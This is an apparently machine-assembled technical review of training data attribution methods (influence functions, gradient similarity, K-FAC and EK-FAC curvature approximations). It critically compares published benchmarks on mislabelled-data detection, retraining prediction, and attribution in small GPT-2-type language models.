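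Any score that grows with the residual can find wrong labels. Sorting the training data by loss puts most mislabelled points at the top, without a Hessian, a query or even a gradient. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) tests self-influence on mislabelled digits. In linear regression, self-influence is the squared residual times the leverage, so only the leverage can improve on sorting by loss. Leverage matters for wrong labels that pull the fit towards themselves. A mislabelled point with a residual of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.95 has a self-influence of 0.24, compared with 0.01 for a point with a residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.01. Sorting by loss would rank the second point higher.

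Hanawa and colleagues' identical-class test requires the top-ranked example to belong to the predicted class. For their identical-subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two larger ones and trained the model on those. The top-ranked example must then come from the same original class as the query, although the model never saw the original labels. An explanation such as "this cat is an animal because this frog is an animal" would fail this test.

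Averaged over all their datasets and models, the gradient cosine passed the subclass test for 75% of queries, and influence passed it for 31%. Their smallest models were logistic regressions with 38 to 140 parameters. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that a random scorer passes with probability 1/C when there are C equally common classes, and the last row in the table uses this result.

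| Score | Vehicles, class | Vehicles, subclass | Image segments, class | Image segments, subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gradient cosine | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Random choice (expected) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

For image segments, the distance between raw inputs passes both tests more than 90% of the time, although it doesn't use the model. Hanawa and colleagues therefore added a randomisation test, which raw distance fails. To pass, a score must rank the training data differently for a trained model and for one with random parameters. But a score that ignores the features and ranks a random member of the predicted class first would pass the class and randomisation tests, even though it contains no information about influence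 beyond the label.

Hanawa and colleagues also explain why the gradient cosine does so well on the class test. In logistic regression with several classes, it equals the cosine between the two inputs times the cosine between the two residual vectors. The residual cosine is never negative for examples with the same label but can be negative for examples with different labels, so the score favours the right class by construction. The residual cosine alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the gradient cosine's success there must depend on the rest of the gradient.

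K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, object that examples of another class can be just as important, because they supply contrast. Two-class logistic regression without an intercept gives an exact example. The training points (1, 2) with label 1 and (−1, −2) with label 0 have identical gradients, so they have the same influence on every query. For a query with label 1, the class test would count the first point as a correct explanation and the second as a mistake.

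They raise a related objection to tests that use a copy of a training example as the query and require the original to rank first. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran such a test on film reviews. Feature distance ranked the original first every time, and the gradient cosine did so in 95.9% of cases, while influence and the dot product almost never did. Distance passes trivially because a copy is at distance zero from the original. With influence, another example can rightly rank first. If two points in a linear regression have the same input and residuals of 0.1 and 1, the second has ten times as much influence as the first on a copy of the first.

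### Stability is not accuracy

K and Søgaard also measured whether scores stay the same when a network is retrained. They trained small image networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 images, and the letter A from B, using about 800. They then compared the scores from pairs of networks that differed only in their random initial parameters. In a separate test, they added a small marker to some training images of one class and labeled them as the other. A network trained on this poisoned data mislabels new images that have the marker, and a good score should identify the poisoned examples as the cause.

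| Score | Spearman correlation, digits | Overlap of top tenth, digits | Spearman correlation, letters | Overlap of top tenth, letters | Found the poisoned letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.014 | 26% | 0.004 | 27% | no |
| Gradient dot product | 0.664 | 59% | 0.909 | 63% | no |
| Representer values | 0.906 | 62% | 0.897 | 64% | no |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.830 | 56% | 0.937 | 63% | yes |
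| Gradient cosine | 0.867 | 55% | 0.824 | 35% | yes |

All five scores found the poisoned digits. K and Søgaard write that the least sensitive scores, representer values and the two gradient similarities, also performed worst downstream. Their results on letters support this for representer values and the gradient dot product, but not for the gradient cosine. Influence, the least stable score, failed on the letters too, so neither high nor low stability predicted success. The poisoning results use scores averaged over 20 networks, whereas the stability figures in the table compare single networks.

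Overlap and rank correlation can lead to different conclusions. Two random rankings would share 10% of their top tenth. Influence had a Spearman correlation of almost zero but an overlap of more than 20%, so some points near the top recurred even though the rest of the order was close to random. For the letters, the gradient cosine had a high rank correlation but barely half the overlap of the dot product.

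A score can be perfectly stable and still wrong. The distance between raw inputs, for example, is stable because it doesn't depend on the initial parameters. In a strictly convex model, every complete training run ends at the same parameters, so every score is stable, even a dot product with half of its signs wrong. Averaging over networks can't fix such errors. With 20 networks, the correlation for the gradient cosine on digits rose to 0.991, which shows that random variation had almost disappeared but doesn't measure how including the Hessian would have changed the scores.

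### A test that would expose the differences

An experimenter can vary the causes of disagreement one at a time in a small logistic regression. A suitable design has 20 features, no ridge term, and classes that overlap enough for the loss to have a minimum. It uses training sets of 200 and 2,000 points, which give average leverages of 0.1 and 0.01, with 0%, 5% or 20% of the labels flipped. A few of the flipped labels should belong to points with high leverage, because otherwise sorting by loss will find them all. Leaving out every point in turn takes 6,600 refits across the six datasets, which a laptop can finish in minutes.

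Varying the condition number needs no further refits, because an invertible linear change of the features can set it to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 without changing exact influence or the leave-one-out effects. The high values are worth creating both through unequal spreads and through correlated features, since standardising fixes only the unequal spreads. Damped influence is also worth computing for each version, first with the damping equal to the smallest eigenvalue and then with it equal to the largest.

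Use at least 100 queries, including some that the model misclassifies and some that it fits almost perfectly. For each query, report these results against both exact influence and the leave-one-out effects:

- the share of correct signs, over all training points and among the 20 with the largest true effects
- the overlap of the ten most helpful points, and of the ten most harmful
- the size error after one rescaling for all queries together, which also shows whether scores are comparable between queries

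Report the spread over queries as well as the average.

Shuffling each substitute's scores among the training points gives a random baseline. This is better than drawing new random numbers because it keeps the proportion of positive scores. If 80% of the true effects and 80% of the scores are positive, a shuffled list gets 68% of the signs right on average. A shuffled top ten shares on average 5% of its points with the true top ten when there are 200 training points, and 0.5% when there are 2,000. Sorting by loss should be a second baseline when the task is to find wrong labels.

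## Neural networks: where the reference itself becomes uncertain

A convex model with a unique minimum provides a definite reference for testing a substitute score, but neural networks often don't. Their loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and two runs on the same data can end at different parameters. Exact influence and the leave-one-out effect can then disagree almost completely, so a substitute that matches one may match the other poorly.

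### When the curvature is zero or negative

A network with just two weights, a and b, shows the problem. It predicts abx for an input x, and its loss is half the squared residual. Suppose the squared training inputs sum to 1 and the best value of the product ab is 1. Every pair of weights with that product fits the data equally well, so the minimum is a curve. At each point on the curve, the Hessian H has one zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse.

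This particular flat direction is harmless, because moving along it doesn't change any prediction. Each example's gradient, −r_i x_i (b, a), is perpendicular to the flat direction (a, −b). If we invert H only in the other direction, the influence is r_q r_i x_q x_i, exactly as in a linear regression with one coefficient.

Negative curvature is a bigger problem. Suppose training has reached a = b = t, with t below 1. All the gradients lie along the diagonal, where the curvature is 3t² − 1. At t = 0.5 it is −0.25, so multiplying by H^-1 reverses the sign of every score. Two examples whose gradients point the same way get a negative influence on each other, although a gradient descent step on either would lower the loss of both. Near t = 0.58 the curvature passes through zero and the scores become arbitrarily large. The gradient dot product has the right sign throughout.

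A common repair replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared loss is. In the two-weight network, the Gauss–Newton curvature along the diagonal is 2t², or 0.5 at t = 0.5. It matches the true curvature when both are evaluated at the minimum.

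The Gauss–Newton matrix can still have many flat directions. For a network with one output, the matrix's rank is at most the number of training points, so there are always flat directions when the network has more parameters than training points. People usually add damping to make the matrix invertible, which moves the influence score towards the dot product of the gradients.

### Where retraining starts

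Flat directions also make the leave-one-out effect ambiguous. Removing A and D from the four-point regression, for example, leaves no unique refitted model, because any coefficients with 3θ_1 − θ_2 = 2 fit B and C equally well. For a quadratic loss, gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to where it started, so the result depends on the starting coefficients:

| Starting coefficients | Coefficients after training on B and C | Query prediction | Change in query loss |
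|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.2 | 6.72 |
| (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 4.4 | −0.42 |
| (1, 1), the fit to all four points | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 0 |

The influence score for removing this pair is 0, which matches only the last row. Influence describes what happens near the fitted parameters, so it is closer to a warm start, which continues training from those parameters, than to a cold start, which retrains from the beginning.

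Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this matters in real networks. They split the gap between influence and cold-start retraining into five parts:

- the difference between a cold and a warm start
- the effect of damping, which keeps the parameters close to their fitted values
- the effect of unfinished training, since a warm start also continues the training that had stopped early
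- the error from extrapolating in a straight line
- the error from solving for H^-1 g_i only approximately

They call the first three parts gaps, because these arise from influence and retraining measuring different quantities, and reserve "errors" for the last two, which come from inaccurate computation.

### A local response that influence does match

Bae and colleagues then defined a reference without the first three gaps, the proximal Bregman response function, or local response for short. Let θ_s be the parameters at which training stopped, and write f_j(θ) for the network's output on training point j. In terms of summed losses, the local response to removing point i is the θ that minimizes

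Σ_j D_j( f_j(θ), f_j(θ_s) ) − loss_i(θ) + (d/2) |θ − θ_s|²

D_j is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss on point j rises above its straight-line approximation at the current output. When the loss is half the squared residual, D_j is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The first term therefore keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to their current values. The second subtracts the loss of the point being removed, and the third is a penalty with the same effect as damping.

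When the old predictions are the targets, θ_s is already a minimum before the point is removed, even if training stopped early. Any movement is then due to the removal and not to further training.

For linear regression the solution has a closed form. Setting the gradient to zero gives a parameter change of

(H + dI − x_i x_i^T)^-1 g_i

Without damping, this is the Newton step from the convex case, H^-1 g_i / (1 − h_i). It equals the true leave-one-out change at the minimum, but it is also defined at any earlier point in training.

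Suppose that training on the four points stopped at coefficients of (0.5, 0.5), where the query loss is 3.125. If we continue with all four points until the training loss reaches its minimum, the query loss falls to 0.5. If we continue without C, it falls only to 1.68, so C is helpful. Comparing 1.68 with the original 3.125 would make C look harmful, because the difference includes the effect of further training. The local response avoids this problem but gives C no effect, because the half-trained model happens to fit C exactly and C only becomes important later in training.

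Bae and colleagues' headline comparison used the predicted and actual changes in test loss when one training example is removed:

| Model | Reference | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Leave-one-out retraining | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Small neural network | Leave-one-out retraining | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| Small neural network | Local response | 0.974 | 0.916 |

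They found the same pattern in image classifiers of increasing size, which they trained on handwritten digits. These are the Pearson correlations with influence:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | Local response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

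Their experiments removed only 20 random examples per network. With 20 points, the correlation between two unrelated lists has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so eight of the ten retraining correlations are within two standard deviations of zero. The correlations in the last column are too high to explain by chance, but for LeNet the Spearman correlation with the local response was only 0.52, so a few large effects probably account for much of the 0.93.

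The first three gaps also accounted for most of the disagreement in regression networks, an autoencoder and a small language model. In the language model, unfinished training contributed the most. In logistic regression with a ridge term, all the gaps and errors were very small.

I think these results show that the usual approximations compute the local response well, but they don't show that it is the right target. How a network would have turned out without a particular photograph is a question about retraining, and influence had almost no correlation with the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that many uses don't need that answer, and that the local response can also identify influential or mislabelled examples.

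Heavy damping also biases comparisons of substitutes against the local response, because it moves that response towards one of them, the gradient dot product. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduced the straight-line and solver errors but widened the gap due to damping. More damping can therefore make influence match the local response better while moving both further from the result of retraining.

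Damping can distort a comparison of solvers. Koh and Liang found LiSSA more accurate than conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used different damping strengths for the two solvers.

### The dispute over fragility

Bae and colleagues were responding to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), in which Basu, Pope and Feizi tested influence estimates on networks ranging from small classifiers to ImageNet models. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks such as LeNet, often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy depended strongly on the network's depth and width, the penalty on large weights, the random approximation of H^-1 and the choice of test points.

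The two groups disagree about small networks and depth. Bae and colleagues found almost no correlation between influence estimates and retraining even in a network with two hidden layers, and no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts. They point out that the earlier retraining references relied on a strong penalty or training until convergence. Both practices make a network behave more like a convex model, which may explain why influence estimates did better in the earlier study's shallow networks.

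In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) first checked influence functions in models that meet the convexity assumptions, then examined the metrics and procedures that people use to validate them. According to Yang and colleagues, they concluded that unstable validation procedures may be responsible for the poor results, rather than non-convexity or too little regularisation.

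Such a test can be unstable, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the true effects of removing single points have a standard deviation of 0.01, while the query loss varies between otherwise identical training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we retrain once without each point, even a score that predicted every true effect perfectly would have an expected correlation of only about 0.1 with the measured changes. To measure one effect of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005, we would need about 800 runs with the point and 800 without it.

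Averaging over runs is one solution, but it discards information about how much the runs differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. For example, a network might give a query a probability of 0.5 in every run that includes a certain training point, but either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal frequency, in runs that leave it out. The mean is 0.5 either way, so a score for the mean effect would be zero, even though including the point makes the model's output far more predictable. The paper reports training examples that drastically change a distribution without necessarily changing its mean.

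They also derive influence functions in a new way, as the limit of unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of a data change through every training step. Unlike the geometric series for a quadratic model, this derivation doesn't assume convexity, so it justifies influence functions for neural networks, which the classical derivation doesn't. But it describes a distribution of possible training runs, so influence estimates can match a single retrained network poorly without contradicting it.

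### Finding wrong labels in neural networks

Given this uncertainty, the dot product can be better than an influence estimate at finding mislabelled points. Yang and colleagues, whose linear test showed close agreement between the two, also compared them on points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units on 200 points, 20 of which had flipped labels. The dot product clearly separated the mislabelled points from the others, while the influence estimate mixed them together. They show this in a plot, without a numerical score.

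They suggest that the approximation of the inverse Hessian was inaccurate. That would have been avoidable, because a laptop can invert the Hessian of a 1,185-parameter network in under a second. I suspect the matrix itself was the larger problem. With one output and 200 training points, the Gauss–Newton matrix has no curvature in at least 985 directions. In those directions, the full Hessian contains only the curvature of the network's own outputs, which can be tiny or negative, so even a precise inverse could give meaningless scores.

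Their larger test used photographs with real labelling mistakes by human annotators. They trained a ResNet-34, removed the 5% of training images that each method scored as most harmful, and retrained five times. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-10N comes in three versions, in which 9%, 17% and 40% of the labels are wrong.

| Score used for removal | CIFAR-10N, 9% | CIFAR-10N, 17% | CIFAR-10N, 40% | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | Average |
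|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 91.62 | 90.25 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
| Gradient dot product | 92.42 | 90.82 | 86.31 | 60.59 | 81.19 | 82.27 |
| LiSSA | 92.13 | 90.98 | 85.97 | 59.24 | 81.93 | 82.05 |
| EK-FAC | 91.76 | 90.47 | 83.25 | 59.91 | 80.89 | 81.26 |
| Squared gradient length | 92.03 | 90.43 | 86.00 | 61.99 | 81.82 | 82.45 |

The dot product beat EK-FAC, a structured approximation of the curvature, on all five datasets. The dot product's lead over LiSSA is less secure. LiSSA did better on two datasets, and the dot product has the higher average only because of CIFAR-100N. Over the other four datasets, LiSSA's average is 0.07 percentage points higher.

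The last row, a score that Yang and colleagues call Self-TracIn, is the most informative. It compares each training gradient with itself, so it uses no information about the validation images, yet its average accuracy was higher than that of the ordinary dot product. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from removing images that the network fitted badly, which doesn't require knowing how an image affects any other prediction.

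Adding checkpoints, as TracIn does, didn't help. TracIn's accuracy averaged 80.07, and on four of the five datasets it was lower than with no images removed. Yang and colleagues got their best average, 82.93, by adding up dot products from five copies of the final network, each with a small fraction of its parameters randomly dropped. Making the copies required no further training.

The dot product's clearest advantage was speed. It ran more than 100 times as fast as LiSSA and EK-FAC, and on Animal-10N it ran more than 800 times as fast as EK-FAC.

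### Better curvature, better retraining predictions

Hong and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and compared five versions of the curvature matrix using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each half.

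They started from the full Hessian and simplified it one step at a time. The first step replaces it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, and the second ignores the curvature between layers. EK-FAC then approximates each layer's matrix using the eigenvectors of two much smaller matrices and corrects the eigenvalues. K-FAC omits that correction. In their summary, the LDS fell along this sequence. The full Hessian did at least as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix, and K-FAC did worst.

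This table shows how much of the total fall in LDS each step caused, in a network with eight layers of 16 units:

| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss–Newton to separate layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Each column adds up to 100% apart from rounding, so these figures are shares of the fall and don't measure its size. Hong and colleagues describe some of them as percentage points of LDS, which is incorrect. The −2% is one exception to the order, because EK-FAC did slightly better than the more exact matrix after 10 epochs.

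The size of the error in the curvature matrix poorly predicted how much LDS fell. After 10 epochs, switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix caused 3.5% of the error in the curvature but 72% of the fall in LDS. Omitting the eigenvalue correction caused 60% of the error but 18% of the fall.

The result for 10 epochs is surprising given the two-weight network, where the part of the Hessian that Gauss–Newton drops gave every score the wrong sign. In Hong and colleagues' partly trained networks, including that part helped more than it hurt. The two-weight network is only one example, so it can't establish how common such errors are. Hong and colleagues kept negative eigenvalues and discarded only eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value. They didn't test other cutoffs or compare the cutoff with damping, so part of the difference between the matrices could come from how they inverted them.

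Both groups can be right because they measured different things. Yang and colleagues looked for training images whose removal improves accuracy, while Hong and colleagues predicted the effects of retraining, for which the curvature matters more.

Hong and colleagues' ranking omits the identity matrix, which would reduce the influence function to a gradient dot product. The dot product could rank below K-FAC because it ignores curvature, or above it because a bad curvature estimate can be worse than none. Testing this would require no retraining, since the 5,000 networks for each setting already provide the reference. It would only require computing the dot products and correlating their sums with the recorded outputs. Adding wrong labels to the same digits would require new networks, but would allow both tasks to be compared on one dataset.

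### Approximations that are close to the dot product

For large models, choosing an influence method over the dot product does not guarantee that the score uses much curvature. DataInf is an example. The Gauss–Newton matrix and similar approximations average a contribution from each training point, and someone who wants influence then adds damping and inverts the average. DataInf swaps the order: it inverts a damped matrix for each training gradient and averages the inverses. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, the inverse for a single gradient is

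(g_i g_i^T + dI)^-1 = (1/d) ( I − g_i g_i^T / (d + |g_i|²) )

so DataInf needs no large matrix inversion. But this formula also limits how much it can correct. The matrix subtracted from I has eigenvalues that add up to less than 1, and averaging over the training points doesn't change that. If a tenth of the gradients' squared length lies in the steepest direction, that direction loses at most a tenth of its weight. The exact inverse might reduce it a hundredfold.

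In a layer with thousands of parameters and gradients spread over many directions, the result is almost the identity matrix divided by d. This helps explain why DataInf behaved so much like the gradient dot product in Wei and colleagues' tests. The approximation can retain more curvature in small blocks of parameters, such as the low-rank adapters that people often train instead of a whole language model. In Yang and colleagues' label test, DataInf had an average accuracy of 81.78, between EK-FAC and LiSSA.

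### A controlled test in language models

Retraining a language model without each training sentence in turn is impossible in practice, so Sindlinger and colleagues trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without all the sentences that had a known property. They kept only test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. This difference is evidence that the first model learned the answer from the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

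They tested four grammatical properties. One was reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" instead of "herself". Another was negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation. The other two concerned sentences like "There are few cars" (not "There are all cars") and questions like "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?"). For each training sentence, they subtracted its score for the incorrect sentence of a pair from its score for the correct one.

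They compared three treatments of the curvature. GradSim has none, TrackStar estimates it from the products of compressed gradients, and the third is K-FAC. All three scale the resulting vectors to unit length, so GradSim is a gradient cosine. The table shows what percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Property | Test questions | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
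|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There are few" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on all four. Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest, but for the "which" questions it found more than twice as many relevant sentences as TrackStar. The wrong curvature correction can therefore make the results worse. TrackStar also reduces the weight of the directions most common among the queries. That could be a disadvantage when all the queries test the same construction, although the experiment did not isolate this cause.

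Sindlinger and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues as evidence that K-FAC approximates the curvature better than the identity matrix does, but Hong and colleagues' experiments don't include that comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues' own results are better support for using K-FAC. They also describe earlier fine-tuning experiments in which K-FAC matched leave-one-out effects better than TrackStar did, but the identity matrix and EK-FAC often performed equally well.

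The eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC barely changed how many relevant sentences reached the top ten, although Hong and colleagues had found that it mattered for the LDS. On a smaller sample of 500,000 sentences, EK-FAC averaged 56.1% over the four properties, and K-FAC without the correction averaged 55.9%.

The way the approximation was applied mattered more for individual scores. When Sindlinger and colleagues scored queries in batches with a further low-rank approximation, the scores had a Spearman correlation of between 0.20 and 0.75 with those from their other versions. The share of relevant sentences in the top ten was still at most 6 percentage points lower than with the best version. This check used only 16 pairs of sentences per property, but it shows that two versions can retrieve relevant sentences about equally well even when most of their rankings differ.

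### Does matching words work as well?

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It uses no gradients or other information from the model. For reflexive pronouns, every sentence in its top ten had the property, compared with 30% for K-FAC. It matched the best gradient method on the "which" questions and did worse on the other two properties.

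The perfect score is weak evidence about influence, because Sindlinger and colleagues identified the reflexive sentences by searching for the pronouns themselves, so matching words was bound to find them. They also searched for particular words to identify negative polarity items, but both sentences in a test pair contain the same item and differ in the negation. Subtracting one BM25 score from the other therefore largely cancels the contribution of the word that defines the property.

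Errors in the sentence filters also affect the comparison. The filter for the "which" questions had a precision and recall of 0.62 in a hand-checked sample of 100 sentences. It therefore left more than a third of the genuine examples out of the target set, and a method that found them would have received no credit.

Some sentences without the property may also have influenced the model. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could teach a model to connect "boy" with "himself" through "his". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highly but that lacked the full property had a related feature like this. The test counts these sentences as mistakes, although removing them might have changed the model's answer.

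The methods did worse on facts than on grammar. For the model trained on general text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a capital and its country. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. TrackStar did best, followed closely by K-FAC. BM25 did worse than the best gradient method, largely because subtracting the score for a wrong answer left only the name of the right answer to match. It improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

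Earlier studies had also found BM25 hard to beat at this task. Sindlinger and colleagues report that BM25 did better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, and better than both TracIn and embedding similarity in a model fine-tuned on new facts. In models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, EK-FAC ranked a supporting document in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

These results would be a serious failure if the models learned facts mainly from sentences that state them, but that is uncertain. For facts that the corpus covered, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points in the general-text model and 3.2 in the Wikipedia model. The full model knew 52 facts that the reduced model did not for the general text, and 261 for Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, two-thirds of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19%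 mentioned both. Sentences that mention only one part are far more common in the corpus, and a model may answer partly from how often it has seen a name.

Some of the single mentions had a more mundane cause. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to unit length. The scaling stops long passages from dominating the list, but it also gives a name more weight when a sentence contains little else, so very short sentences can rank high.

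They trained each model only once, so their results don't show how much the rankings would change with another random start.
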